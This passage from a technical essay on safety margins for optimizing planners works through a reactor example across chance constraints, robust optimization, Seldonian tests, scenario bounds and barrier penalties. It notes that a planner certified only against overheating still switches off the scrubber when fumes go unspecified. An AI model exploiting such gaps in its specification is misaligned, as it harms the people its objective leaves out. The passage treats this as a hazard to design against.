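At a risk level of 5 per cent, the square root is about 4.36, so the reactor needs a margin of 21.8 degrees. The planner chooses 128.2 °C, for a yield of 78.6. If the engineers knew that the error was normally distributed, a margin of 1.645 standard deviations, or 8.2 degrees, would be enough, and the yield would be 84.7.

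| Permitted risk | Margin for a normal error | Yield | Margin for any distribution | Yield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4.2 | 86.1 | 10.0 | 84.0 |
| 5% | 8.2 | 84.7 | 21.8 | 78.6 |
| 1% | 11.6 | 83.3 | 49.7 | 60.2 |
| 0.1% | 15.5 | 81.7 | 158 | none |

*Chance-constrained allocation of UFLS candidate feeders under high penetration of distributed generation* (2022), a study of emergency disconnection in power grids, notes that the distribution-free margin is larger at every risk level. The gap widens quickly as the permitted risk falls. At a permitted risk of 0.1 per cent, the distribution-free margin would require the reactor to run at −8 °C. A mean and a variance alone therefore cannot support the very low failure probabilities that a safety case usually needs.

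The extra 13.6 degrees at the 5 per cent level protect against distributions with a rare, large error. In the worst one, the reactor runs away at about 151 °C with a probability of 95 per cent and at 128.2 °C with a probability of 5 per cent. A partly blocked cooling pipe could produce a distribution like this. Engineers who can rule out such distributions need less margin. For example, if they know that the error is symmetric, Chebyshev's inequality lowers the margin to 15.8 degrees and raises the yield to 81.5.

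The 5 per cent describes the engineers' uncertainty about a fixed number. If the model's limit is 12 degrees too high, 141.8 °C is unsafe every day, and in every other plant that shares the error.

When many coefficients are uncertain, σ becomes the standard deviation of the whole constraint and depends on the plan. Calafiore and El Ghaoui derived convex conditions for linear constraints of this kind, so problems that include them are practical to solve. In the earlier two-feed example, suppose the heat released per kilogram has a standard deviation of 0.5 for feed A and 0.1 for feed B, and the errors are uncorrelated. Protection at the 5 per cent level changes the plan from 50 kilograms of A to about 39 of B and 2 of A, because feed A earns only slightly more and a plan that relies on it needs a much larger margin.

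*Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* applies this margin to an agent's total cost, so the average cost can equal its limit only if the cost never varies.

### A small divergence from the data

Very different distributions can share a mean and a variance. With enough data, engineers can instead start from a reference distribution, often the recorded outcomes, and allow only distributions close to it. A φ-divergence measures closeness by comparing the probabilities that two distributions give to each outcome. One example is the chi-squared divergence. If an outcome has probability q under the reference and p under the other distribution, the chi-squared divergence is defined here as half the average of (p/q − 1)² over the reference distribution.

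Duchi and Namkoong (2016), in *Variance-based regularization with convex objectives*, consider n recorded losses with a mean of z̄ and a variance of s². The reference gives each loss a weight of 1/n. If the ambiguity set contains all weights with a divergence of at most ρ/n from the reference, the worst-case average is

z̄ + √(2ρs²/n).

To see why, write each weight as 1/n + uᵢ. The changes uᵢ add up to zero, and their squares add up to at most 2ρ/n². They raise the average by Σ uᵢ(zᵢ − z̄), which is at most √(2ρs²/n) by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. The increase reaches this bound when each uᵢ is proportional to zᵢ − z̄, which shifts weight from good outcomes to bad ones. If this would make some weight negative, the formula overestimates the worst case.

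Suppose a rule limits the reactor's average emissions to 85 units per batch, and engineers have tried two settings for 100 batches each. The first averaged 80 units with a standard deviation of 10, and the second averaged 79 with a standard deviation of 30. With ρ = 3, the penalties are 2.4 and 7.3 units. The worst-case averages are 82.4 and 86.3, so only the first setting passes. The second fails despite its slightly lower measured average because that average is much less certain.

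A ball like this can also surround a normal distribution. In a chi-squared ball of radius 0.005, the probability of an event can rise from q to at most q + 0.1√(q(1 − q)). To keep the reactor's worst-case risk at 5 per cent, the planner must keep the risk under the normal distribution at about 3.2 per cent. This requires a margin of 9.2 degrees, only one degree more than before.

But the distributions in Duchi and Namkoong's ball only reweight recorded outcomes, so if none of the 100 batches exploded, they all give an explosion zero probability. *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance* (2016) describes the same problem for balls based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, another common choice.

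### A Wasserstein ball around the data

The Wasserstein distance avoids this problem because it accounts for how far apart outcomes are. It is the smallest average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into another. For example, a distribution that puts runaway at exactly 150 °C is three degrees from one that puts it at exactly 147 °C. A Wasserstein ball around the data therefore includes distributions with unrecorded outcomes, as long as those outcomes are close to recorded ones or sufficiently rare.

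Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2015), in *Data-Driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric*, show that the worst-case average loss over a ball of radius r is at most

(average loss in the data) + rL,

where L is the loss's steepest slope as the uncertain quantity changes, also called its Lipschitz constant. The formula is exact if the loss is convex in the uncertain quantity and that quantity can take any real value. If physics rules out some values, the true worst case may be milder.

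The formula doesn't apply directly to a loss of 1 for an explosion and 0 otherwise, because this loss jumps and so has no steepest slope. A simple case can still be worked out by hand. Suppose the reference distribution puts runaway at exactly 150 °C and the planner leaves s degrees of slack. Lowering the runaway temperature by s degrees with probability r/s uses up the whole radius r, so the worst-case risk is r/s when s is at least r. With a radius of one degree and 20 degrees of slack, the worst-case risk is 5 per cent. With no slack, it is 100 per cent for any positive radius.

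Engineers can also limit the conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), the average of the worst fraction ε of outcomes. If this average is within the limit, the chance of a violation is at most ε. CVaR depends on how large the violations are, so it has no jump at the limit. According to Kuhn and colleagues' survey, the Wasserstein penalty for CVaR is rL/ε, or rL/√ε if the distance uses squared movements.

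The radius controls how cautious the method is. *Distributionally Robust Optimization for Sequential Decision Making* (2018) explains that a radius of zero means trusting the data completely, while a large enough radius gives ordinary robust optimization over all possible outcomes.

### When the penalty moves the best option

A penalty on a constraint moves the limit inward, so the planner must also move any solution with less slack than the penalty requires. This happens even if the penalty is the same for every option, as in the reactor, where each temperature needs the same margin.

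A penalty changes which option is best only if the penalty differs between options. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn point out that if L is the same for every decision, then for any radius the robust problem has the same solutions as the original one.

For example, suppose the reactor's true yield is y(t) + z, where z is uncertain and averages zero in the data. The worst case lowers the yield by r at every temperature, so the planner still chooses 150 °C. If the true yield is instead y(t) + z(t − 100), errors grow with distance from 100 °C, and the penalty becomes r(t − 100). With r = 0.4, the best temperature falls to 140 °C, which leaves ten degrees of slack. With r = 0.2, the penalized yield is still rising at 150 °C, so the planner stays there.

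The threshold is r = 0.3, the multiplier at 150 °C. A penalty on the objective moves the planner away from a limit only if the penalty grows faster per degree than the yield. Uncertainty about performance may therefore create slack by accident, but it is no substitute for a margin on the safety constraint.

### Choosing the radius

If the ball contains the true distribution, every option's worst-case loss over the ball is at least its true average loss. Because this bound holds for all options simultaneously, it remains valid however thoroughly the optimizer searches, so the method can deal with the optimizer's curse when the error comes from having too little data.

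Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn give a radius for which the ball contains the true distribution with probability at least 1 − β. With N samples of m uncertain numbers, and N large enough, it is

r = (log(c₁/β)/(c₂N))^(1/max(m, 2)),

where c₁ and c₂ are constants that depend on the distribution's tails and on m. (The case m = 2 needs a slightly different formula.) The samples must be independent draws from the true distribution, and extreme values must become rare at least exponentially fast. Under these conditions, the true average loss of the chosen option is no higher than the computed worst case, with probability at least 1 − β.

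This radius shrinks slowly as data is added if there are many uncertain numbers. Halving it takes four times as much data with one uncertain number, but 1,024 times as much with ten. The radius is also larger than necessary, so Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn recommend choosing it by cross-validation or bootstrapping, which compare candidate values by repeatedly splitting or resampling the data. This usually improves performance, but their theorem no longer guarantees the result.

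For the chi-squared ball, Duchi and Namkoong choose ρ in proportion to log(1/δ) for a confidence of 1 − δ. The penalty then shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. By contrast, the moment-based margin doesn't disappear as data accumulate. Even if the engineers knew the mean and variance exactly, they would still need a margin of 21.8 degrees at the 5 per cent level, because those two numbers don't determine the distribution.

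### Data from ordinary operation

All these guarantees concern the distribution that produced the samples, but an optimizer may move the system to conditions where the distribution is different. Suppose engineers estimate the reactor model's error from readings taken between 100 and 120 °C, where the error averages zero. Above 130 °C, deposits form in the cooling pipes and lower the true runaway temperature by 12 degrees. If the planner chooses a setting above 130 °C, the error distribution there is 12 degrees from the one in the data, so a ball with a radius of one degree does not contain it.

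More readings from the same range make the problem harder to notice, because they shrink the radius and make the engineers more confident in a distribution that doesn't apply at the planner's setting.

Aboudonia and Hovakimyan (2026), in *Distributionally Robust and Safe Imitation Learning*, distinguish distribution shifts caused by a policy's own choices from those caused by uncertainty about the environment. They address policy-induced shifts with a separate training method and environmental uncertainty with distributionally robust control. *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that methods for preventing violations at run time often lose their formal guarantees when the environment changes.

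One response is to let the ambiguity set depend on the decision, as in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Decision Dependent Ambiguity Sets* (2018). For example, the engineers could assume a normal error whose standard deviation is 5 degrees up to 120 °C and grows by 0.2 degrees for each degree above that. At a 5 per cent risk level, the planner would then choose 136.4 °C instead of 141.8 °C, for a yield of 82.5. This requires a larger safety margin at unfamiliar settings, but the engineers can't tell from ordinary operating data whether 0.2 is the right rate.

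### A drone that aims for a corner

A simulation in *Distributionally Robust Indirect-Feedback Stochastic MPC with Gelbrich Ambiguity Sets* (Sun, Cescon and colleagues, 2026) shows a drawback this protection can have when the objective leads to a limit. A drone has to fly to the corner between a wall and the floor, so its target lies on two safety limits, and a steady wind pushes it towards both. For each limit, the average of the worst 20 per cent of outcomes has to stay on the safe side.

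The standard controller uses the mean-variance margin, which is two standard deviations at this risk level. The robust controller allows for errors in the estimated mean and covariance by adding a term proportional to r/√ε. In steady flight, this increases the margin at the wall from 10 to 45 centimetres.

The researchers then simulated 2,000 flights with disturbances whose mean and covariance were at the edge of the ambiguity set. The violation rate in the table is the highest rate for any single limit at any one moment, and the cost combines distance from the target with control effort.

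| Controller | Highest violation rate | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| Standard margin | 14% | 0 |
| Larger variance only | 9.2% | 0.7% |
| Wasserstein ball | 1.2% | 14.6% |
| Robust mean and covariance | 0.45% | 17.4% |
| True mean and covariance known | 3.2% | 1.1% |

The standard controller's violation rate was below 20 per cent, but its worst 20 per cent of outcomes averaged about a centimetre beyond the wall, so it broke the stricter CVaR limit. Assuming a larger variance didn't reliably fix this because the wind had shifted the mean.

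The controller that knew the true mean and covariance met the limit for only 1.1 per cent more than the standard cost. Most of the robust controller's extra cost therefore came from protecting against disturbances that didn't occur. The robust controller met the limit even when the error in the mean and covariance was 1.5 times the radius, which suggests that it was more cautious than these tests required. If the wind is easy to measure, measuring it may be better than enlarging the ambiguity set.

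The researchers chose the radius themselves, so the study doesn't test whether a radius estimated from data would have been suitable. The guarantee also assumes that disturbances are independent from one moment to the next, so it doesn't cover sustained gusts.

In other problems, robustness can reduce performance much less. In *Distributionally Robust Data-Driven Predictive Control for Stochastic LTI Systems* (2026), the robust controller's average cost was 0.3065 at the highest level of zero-mean noise, compared with 0.3062 for a standard controller. When the noise had a nonzero mean, the robust controller's cost was slightly lower, at 0.256 compared with 0.263. Both differences are much smaller than the variation between runs.

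### Errors outside the ambiguity set

Distributionally robust optimization varies the distribution of the uncertain quantity but keeps the loss and the constraints fixed. It can represent a misplaced limit if the engineers give the limit a distribution and require a margin for it.

They can't do this for an omitted variable. In the earlier example with a variable feed rate, the ambiguity set would help only if it depended on that rate.

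Distributionally robust optimization is even less able to correct for a missing requirement, because the world model may be perfectly accurate and leave no uncertainty to represent. If the specification omits toxic fumes, guarding against every distribution with the same mean and variance, rather than assuming a normal distribution, lowers the temperature from 141.8 to 128.2 °C, but the planner still switches off the scrubber.

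## Safety tests that account for the search

Before using a plan, engineers can also test it on data. An ordinary statistical test assumes that nobody chose the plan by looking at its test results. An optimizer breaks this assumption when it searches for the best plan that passes the test.

Thomas, da Silva and colleagues (2017) explain in *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* that searching many options can make a safety test much less reliable. Suppose a planner picks the highest-scoring option that the data support as safe with confidence 1 − δ. For any one unsafe option, the chance that the data wrongly support it is at most δ. But the planner may search a large set of options Θ, and a single such error can make it return an unsafe option if that option scores well. The chance that the planner returns an unsafe option can therefore be as high as min{1, δ|Θ|}, where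 |Θ| is the number of options.

For example, let δ be 5 per cent and suppose twenty unsafe options outscore every safe one. If the test's errors on these options are independent, the planner returns an unsafe option 64 per cent of the time. In the worst case, where no two of them ever pass together, it always returns an unsafe option. This is the optimizer's curse with a safety test in place of an estimated value.

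The argument applies to confidence bounds and likelihoods. A Bayesian probability of safety avoids the problem, but only if the prior is right.

### Seldonian algorithms

Thomas and colleagues instead place the requirement on the algorithm that chooses the option. Let D be the data, a(D) the option that algorithm a returns, and g(x) a measure of harm that is positive when option x is unsafe. The designer must ensure that

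Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ.

The probability here comes from the data. If many plants each collected their own data and ran the algorithm, no more than a share δ of them should expect to receive an unsafe option. Thomas and colleagues call such algorithms Seldonian, after Hari Seldon, a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*. Their basic method has three steps:

1. Split the data into two parts. Their regression algorithm puts 20 per cent in the first part and 80 per cent in the second.
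2. Use the first part to select a single candidate, the best option that seems likely to pass the test.
3. Calculate an upper confidence bound on the candidate's harm from the second part. Return the candidate if the bound is within the limit, and otherwise return "no solution found".

Suppose a planner designs a control rule for the reactor, and average emissions must not exceed 85 units per batch. The engineers have records of 1,000 past batches and can calculate what any rule would have emitted in each. The planner uses the first 200 to choose a candidate rule, and the safety test uses the remaining 800. Emissions vary between batches with a standard deviation of 30 units. With δ at 5 per cent, Student's t-test requires a margin of about 1.7 units, so the candidate passes if its average over the 800 batches is at most 83.3. In the general version of the algorithm, the selection step doubles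 this margin to make the candidate less likely to fail the test, so the planner looks for the best rule that averages at most 81.5 on the first 200 batches.

The planner can compare a billion rules on the first 200 batches without raising the limit on the chance of an unsafe output, because it tests only one of them on the other 800. The search may still favour rules that look cleaner on the first 200 batches than they are, but such rules tend to fail the test. A harder search can therefore lead to more failed tests.

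The t-test is only approximate because it assumes that the average is normally distributed. Hoeffding's inequality needs only a known range, but it requires a larger margin. If emissions can lie anywhere between 0 and 200 units, the margin is 8.7 units, compared with 1.7 for the t-test. Thomas and colleagues simulated a program that predicts job applicants' ability without favouring one group. The Hoeffding version needed about 500,000 records to return a solution more than half the time, while the t-test version needed about 1,500.

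They also predicted the university grades of 43,303 Brazilian students from nine entrance exams. Ordinary linear regression favoured men over women by an average of 0.28 grade points, relative to the grades they actually got. The t-test version had to keep this gap below 0.05, and it kept it to 0.03. In another experiment, algorithms adjusted insulin doses for a simulated diabetes patient. A standard algorithm often made dangerously low blood sugar more common, even though its objective penalized it. The Seldonian algorithm never did so in 200 trials, and it could improve the treatment with three to six months of data.

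An algorithm that always returned "no solution found" would also satisfy the requirement, so the objective has to reward useful answers. The method suits problems with an acceptable fallback, such as a patient's existing treatment or the control rule a plant already uses. It is less suitable if every available choice is new.

### The scenario approach

Unlike a Seldonian test, which sets most of the data aside, the scenario approach optimizes on all of it and still limits the risk of the result. Engineers collect N samples, called scenarios, of the uncertain quantities, and the optimizer finds the best plan that meets the constraint in every one. The plan's violation probability V is the chance that it breaks the constraint in a new scenario.

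Campi and Garatti (2008), in *The Exact Feasibility of Randomized Solutions of Uncertain Convex Programs*, limit the chance that V is too high. For a plan with d variables, the bound is

Pr(V > ε) ≤ Σ C(N, i) εⁱ(1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ⁱ, summed over i from 0 to d − 1,

where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i scenarios from N. The right-hand side is the chance of getting fewer than d heads in N tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability ε. *Sequential Randomized Algorithms for Convex Optimization in the Presence of Uncertainty* (2013) lists the usual conditions: the scenarios are independent draws from one distribution, the problem is convex for each of them, and it always has a unique best solution.

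The reactor example shows where the formula comes from when d = 1. Suppose the runaway temperature varies from batch to batch, and engineers have measured it in 100 test batches. The planner sets the reactor to the lowest measured value. This setting is too hot for more than 5 per cent of future batches only if none of the 100 measurements fell in the lowest 5 per cent of the distribution. The probability of that is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 0.6 per cent, whatever the shape of the distribution.

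Now take the plant that divides its production between two feeds, each with an uncertain heat output. If the optimizer finds the best plan that would have stayed cool in all 100 test batches, the chance that it would overheat in more than 5 per cent of future batches is at most

0.95¹⁰⁰ + 100 × 0.05 × 0.95⁹⁹ ≈ 3.7 per cent.

With ten feeds and the same 100 batches, the bound is 97 per cent, which gives almost no assurance. The engineers would need 311 batches to bring it down to 5 per cent.

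### Why few supporting scenarios mean less risk

The number of variables matters because it limits how many scenarios can determine the plan. *On Repetitive Scenario Design* (2016) defines a support constraint as one whose removal would improve the best achievable score. In a convex problem with d variables, at most d scenarios can impose such a constraint.

If the engineers' plan fails in a new scenario, adding that scenario to their original N would force the plan to change, so it would be a support constraint of the enlarged problem. At most d of the N + 1 scenarios are support constraints, and each scenario is equally likely to be the new one. The plan therefore fails in a new scenario with an average probability of at most d/(N + 1). With 100 batches, that bound is about 2 per cent for two feeds and 10 per cent for ten.

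If only two batches determine the plan, the optimizer would have found the same plan from those two alone, so the other 98 resemble fresh tests that the plan has passed. A plan that depends on ten batches has passed only 90 such tests, and the optimizer has had more freedom to fit the particular batches in the sample.

Campi and Garatti's bound is exact when the number of support constraints always equals the number of variables, but many problems have fewer support constraints than variables. *Wait and judge*, also by Campi and Garatti, shows that engineers can count the support constraints after solving the problem. If a ten-variable plan has only two support constraints, its risk is close to that of a two-variable plan. Sometimes engineers can also know in advance that the number will be small. *Randomized Solutions to Convex Programs with Multiple Chance Constraints* (2012) improves the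 bound for constraints that leave some directions completely free.

As with the Seldonian test, searching harder doesn't weaken the guarantee, because the bound already applies to the exact optimum. The guarantee does weaken when the planner has more variables to adjust. Engineers also need a lot of data to show that a violation is very unlikely. Even with one variable, they need about 30,000 scenarios to be 95 per cent confident that the violation probability is below one in 10,000.

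The convexity requirement is a further obstacle for most AI planners. *Scenario optimization with constraint relaxation in a non-convex setup* (Garatti and Campi, 2023) extends the theory to non-convex problems and covers methods that may violate some of the sampled constraints. In control problems, a scenario can be a whole sequence of disturbances, such as gusts of wind over the next minute (*Scenario-based Data-Enabled Predictive Control*, 2026).

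### Conformal Policy Control

A planner may have a new policy that is too risky to use as it is, but could still be useful in moderation. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, mix such a policy with an older one that is known to be safe. Let π₀(a) be the probability that the safe policy takes action a, and π₁(a) the probability that the optimized policy does. The mixed policy takes each action with a probability proportional to

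min(π₁(a), βπ₀(a)).

The cap β limits how much more often the new policy may take any action than the safe policy does. A very small β reproduces the safe policy, and a large one leaves the optimized policy unchanged.

Suppose the reactor's operators run 90 per cent of batches at 120 °C and 10 per cent at 140 °C, while an optimized policy would reverse these shares. One batch in ten exceeds an emissions limit at 140 °C, and none does at 120 °C.

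| Cap β | Share of batches at 140 °C | Share of batches over the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.11 | 10% | 1% |
| 1 | 50% | 5% |
| 3 | 75% | 7.5% |
| 9 | 90% | 9% |

If the plant tolerates violations in 5 per cent of batches, the right cap is 1. The planner has to estimate the last column from the operators' records. With a cap of 1, it would use 140 °C five times as often as the operators did, so each recorded batch at 140 °C gets five times the weight. As a precaution, the planner adds an imaginary batch with the worst possible outcome. It then tries caps in increasing order and stops at the first whose estimated harm exceeds the tolerance.

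To limit the optimizer's curse, the method never skips past a cap that fails to reach a bolder one that happens to pass. If α is the tolerated average harm and B the greatest possible harm, Prinster and colleagues prove that the average harm of the chosen policy is at most

α + max(α, B − α) × s,

where s measures how much the chosen cap changes, in relative terms, when one record is replaced by another. If α is 5 per cent, B is 1 and s is 2 per cent, the bound is 6.9 per cent.

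The method requires a policy whose risk is already within the tolerance, and the probability that each policy takes each action. It doesn't require a correct model of how actions cause harm. The probabilities are often easy to get because developers can calculate them for their own policy. A safe policy is easy to find if operators have years of safe records, but a new kind of plant may not have one. The proof uses exact weights, which require too much computation in practice, so the experiments used approximations.

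A small language model generated sequences of symbols in a task that imitates the design of biological molecules. Without a cap on violations, over 80 per cent of its sequences soon broke the task's rules. The method limited this share, and tolerances above 60 per cent produced slightly better designs than having no cap, probably because the model wasted fewer trials on invalid sequences. In three tasks where a system chose which data to learn from, the method kept violations at the target of 20 per cent while the system's predictions improved. It also kept violations below a 40 per cent target in a two-variable optimization problem, where a standard method exceeded the target at every setting tried.

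A fourth experiment, on medical question answering, tested a related method that filters out doubtful claims instead of changing a policy. The method kept the share of false claims at or below each target. None of these experiments tested failure rates as low as a chemical plant would need, and a "violation" in the design tasks was only an invalid proposal.

### What the data must represent

All three guarantees require the future to resemble the source of the data, but they differ in which changes they allow the planner to cause. The standard scenario approach assumes that the plan doesn't affect the distribution of scenarios. Like a fixed ambiguity set, it can therefore fail if running hotter causes deposits in the cooling pipes.

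Conformal Policy Control and the Seldonian insulin algorithm account for changes in the system's own choices by reweighting past records. This works only for choices that appear often enough in the records. If the operators never ran the reactor at 150 °C, the capped policy won't either. Reweighting also doesn't correct for changes in the surroundings, such as a new supplier whose feed is less pure.

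The guarantees also limit different things. A Seldonian test limits the chance of returning an unsafe option. The scenario bound limits the chance that a plan fails too often. Conformal Policy Control limits only the average harm across both possible sets of records and future batches, so an unlucky set of records can produce a policy whose harm is well above the tolerance.

### Testing a revised plan on the same data

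Suppose the emissions rule fails its Seldonian test, and the planner revises it and tests it again on the same 800 batches. If each test has a 5 per cent chance of passing an unsafe rule, the chance of passing at least one in ten attempts can reach 50 per cent. The engineers can keep the total at 5 per cent by allowing each test only a 0.5 per cent chance of error, which raises the margin from 1.7 to 2.7 units. Thomas and colleagues make the same correction in their insulin algorithm, which tests a short list of candidate treatments on one set of data.

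The correction grows slowly with the number of rules. Even a million rules would require a margin of only about 5.7 units, although the t-test's approximation is less reliable at such extreme confidence levels.

Dividing δ by ten requires a list of candidate rules that doesn't depend on the test data. A planner that receives only the news that a rule has failed still meets this requirement, because the rules it would try after one failure, after two, and so on could have been listed in advance. But if it also receives the measured emissions, it can adjust the next rule to suit those 800 batches. The number of rules it might have tried is then far larger than the number it did try, and dividing δ by ten is not enough. New test data would restore the original guarantee.

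In the scenario approach, the bound holds however many plans the optimizer rejects while solving the problem, but not if engineers change the problem after seeing the solution. If they solve ten versions of the two-feed problem on the same 100 batches and keep the one they like best, the bound rises from 3.7 to 37 per cent. Fifty more batches would bring it back to about 4 per cent, provided they chose the ten versions beforehand.

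Conformal Policy Control can try many caps on the same records because its proof covers how it chooses among them. The proof does not cover retraining the optimized policy to do better on those records after seeing a disappointing cap, then recalibrating it on them. Prinster and colleagues keep training and calibration records separate, and developers who retrain this way need new calibration records.

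### Harm that nobody measures

Each method certifies a plan against a stated measure of harm. Thomas and colleagues say that their method doesn't address harms the user never considered. If the measure covers only overheating, a plan that switches off the scrubber can pass all three tests.

Even when the measure is right, the safety test's margin shrinks as data accumulate. Thomas and colleagues found that their regression algorithms then settle just below the largest gap between men and women that the test allows. They wanted to treat men and women as equally as possible, so they added a penalty on the gap to the objective. In the grades experiment, the strongest penalty they tried reduced the gap from 0.03 to 0.00 grade points, after rounding. A penalty alone gives no guarantee, because too small a weight would leave a large gap, but the chosen rule still has to pass the safety test.

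## Barrier penalties and graded margins

Thomas and colleagues penalized the gap between men and women, so their algorithm favored solutions further from its limit. Designers can do the same for any limit by adding a penalty to the objective that grows as slack shrinks. They can also write a specification that measures how much slack a plan has, not only whether it passes.

### The logarithmic barrier

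A logarithmic barrier adds a multiple of the logarithm of the slack to the objective. For the reactor, the planner's task becomes to

maximize y(t) + μ log(150 − t),

where the designer chooses the positive weight μ. Using up one degree of slack lowers the logarithm by 0.02 when the planner has 50 degrees left, and by 0.69 when it has two. As the slack approaches zero, the logarithm falls without bound, so the planner never chooses 150 °C, however small μ is.

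With s degrees of slack, heating the reactor by one more degree costs about μ/s points and adds about 0.3 + 0.01s points of yield. The planner stops where the two are equal:

s(0.3 + 0.01s) = μ.

With μ = 4, the slack is 10 degrees and the planner chooses 140 °C. The slack falls to 3.0 degrees with μ = 1 and 0.33 degrees with μ = 0.1. As μ shrinks, the term 0.01s becomes negligible and the slack approaches μ/0.3, where 0.3 is the multiplier at 150 °C.

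Boyd and Vandenberghe show that in a convex problem with m limits, the barrier solution meets the KKT conditions except that each limit's slack times its multiplier equals μ instead of zero. The barrier lowers the best score by at most mμ. For the reactor, that bound is 4 points and the actual loss is 3.5.

When there are several limits, this rule leaves the least slack on the limit that the planner would gain most by crossing. In the earlier data-centre example, one more machine-hour in total was worth 2, and one more hour for the first customer was worth 1. With μ = 4, the barrier leaves two hours of slack on the total and four on the first customer's limit (ignoring the rule that hours can't be negative). The formula doesn't account for which limit the engineers are less sure of, or which would do more harm if it were wrong. To include those differences, they would have to give each limit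 its own weight.

A barrier penalty leaves a large margin where doing so reduces the objective only slightly. With a verified limit of 179 °C and μ = 4, the planner chooses 159.5 °C, where the yield is only 2.1 points lower than at the limit.

Many solvers use barriers without leaving any slack in the final answer. *Interior-point methods*, a chapter of Boyd and Vandenberghe's textbook, describes a method that Fiacco and McCormick proposed in the 1960s. The solver finds the best point for a large μ, reduces μ, starts again from the point it found, and repeats until μ is negligible. In the reactor, dividing μ by ten each time takes the planner from 140 °C to 148.7 °C, then to 149.87 °C. The barrier only guides the search, so a planner that uses an interior-point solver ends up at the boundary like any other exact maximizer.

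The barrier is still useful during such a search if each trial happens in a real plant. The method in *A safe exploration approach to constrained Markov decision processes* (2023) moves toward its solution from inside the permitted set, so the policies it tries along the way are also within the limits. This depends on choosing the step size carefully, since a step that is too long can jump over the barrier.

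### When yield becomes more valuable

Suppose the price of the product doubles, so the planner's objective becomes 2y(t) + 4 log(150 − t). The planner then chooses 144.4 °C. If the price instead rises tenfold, it chooses 148.7 °C. By the engineers' estimate of the model's error, the chance that the setting is unsafe is 2.3 per cent at the original price, 13 per cent at double the price and 40 per cent at ten times the price. A fixed margin of 10 degrees would have kept the setting at 140 °C at all three prices.

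Multiplying the yield by ten has the same effect as dividing μ by ten. Interior-point solvers reduce μ to move the solution towards the boundary, so the price rise has the same effect, even though nobody intended it. Boyd and Vandenberghe compare the solution to a particle that the objective pulls towards a wall while the wall pushes back with a force inversely proportional to the distance. A stronger pull moves the particle closer, but it never touches the wall.

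An operator who knows about this can raise μ in step with the price. But the slack depends on how much the planner gains from each extra degree, and price is only one influence on that gain. If a new catalyst added 0.4 points of yield per degree at the old price, the planner would choose 144.7 °C with μ = 4. A more capable planner that found a better use for the heat would have the same effect, even with the objective and specification unchanged.

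The designer can also combine the two methods by placing the barrier at 140 °C instead of 150 °C. With μ = 4, the planner then chooses 131.7 °C at the normal price and 139.0 °C at ten times the price. The gap between the chosen temperature and the barrier still shrinks as the price rises, but the 10 °C margin between the barrier and 150 °C remains.

Barriers also have practical drawbacks. *Learning to Price Electricity for Optimal Demand Response* (2026) considers using a barrier to keep a pricing policy within a limit, but warns that the calculations become numerically unstable near the boundary and that the barrier's weight is hard to tune.

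### Penalties that the planner can afford

A finite penalty lowers the planner's score only when it goes over the limit. Suppose the objective is the yield minus 1 point for each degree above 150 °C. Going over the limit adds at most 0.3 points of yield per degree, so the planner stops at 150 °C. Milosevic, Müller and Scherf (2025), in *Central Path Proximal Policy Optimization*, prove more generally that if the penalty per unit of violation in a convex problem is greater than the multiplier, the penalized problem has the same solutions as the one with a hard limit.

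This protection also depends on the price. If the price doubles, the multiplier rises to 0.6 and the planner stays at 150 °C. If the price rises tenfold, the multiplier rises to 3 and the planner heats the reactor to 170 °C, 20 degrees over the limit, because the higher yield adds 40 points and the penalty subtracts only 20.

Under a smooth penalty, the planner can gain by exceeding the limit slightly, whatever the price. Suppose the penalty for v degrees above the limit is 0.145v². The first fraction of a degree then adds almost no penalty, so the planner chooses 151 °C even at the normal price. Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon note in *CSPO* (2026) that such penalties typically match a hard limit only as their weight goes to infinity. But very large weights magnify errors in the estimates that a learning system uses.

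Some designs combine a barrier with a finite penalty. A logarithmic barrier is undefined beyond the limit, which is a problem for a learning system that sometimes lands there. *Proactive Constrained Policy Optimization with Preemptive Penalty* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) therefore replaces the last part of the barrier with a straight line that continues past the limit. The penalty starts to rise before the planner reaches the limit and keeps rising if the planner goes over.

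For the reactor, with the weight set to 1, the barrier is an ordinary logarithm until the slack falls to one degree. Beyond that point, the penalty rises by a constant 1 point per degree. The planner chooses 147 °C at the normal price. At ten times that price, it crosses the barrier and settles at 170 °C, as it did with the simple penalty. A true logarithmic barrier with the same weight would have stopped it at 149.7 °C.

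### Back-off in process control

Chemical engineers have long dealt with optima at the limits of their plants. *A mixed-integer formulation for back-off under constrained predictive control* states that the economic optimum of a chemical plant in steady operation generally lies where several constraints meet. Disturbances would keep pushing a plant run there over its limits. Krishnamoorthy and Skogestad (2020) describe the simplest solution, which is to hold each active constraint at its limit, possibly with a safety margin called back-off.

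The right back-off depends on the disturbances and on how well the control system suppresses them. Suppose the reactor's temperature fluctuates around its setting with a standard deviation of 2 degrees. A back-off of 4 degrees, to a setting of 146 °C, keeps the temperature below 150 °C about 97.7 per cent of the time and gives a yield of 86.2. A thermostat that halved the fluctuations would allow a setting of 148 °C and a yield of 86.9. The method in *Chance Constrained Policy Optimization for Process Control and Optimization* (2020) searches for the smallest back-off that keeps the chance of a violation below a chosen level.

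Back-off also matters during the search for the best setting. *Constraint back-offs for safe, sufficient excitation* (2015) studies searches that run small experiments around a plant's current setting to find a better one. In one test problem, the search came close to the optimum without back-off but repeatedly violated the constraints on the way.

A back-off sized for fluctuations doesn't cover an error in the limit itself. If the model's runaway temperature also has an error with a standard deviation of 5 degrees, independent of the fluctuations, the combined standard deviation is about 5.4. The same level of protection then requires a back-off of 10.8 degrees, so the setting falls to 139.2 °C. The better thermostat would raise it by only 0.6 degrees, because most of the uncertainty now comes from the model. An operator who installed that thermostat and raised the setting as far as the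 earlier calculation suggested would have far too little margin.

The table compares a fixed back-off with the other designs. The temperatures are those the planner chooses at one, two and ten times the normal price.

| Design | Normal | Double | Tenfold | Who sets the distance | What can erode it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard limit at 150 °C | 150 | 150 | 150 | Nobody | There is no slack to erode |
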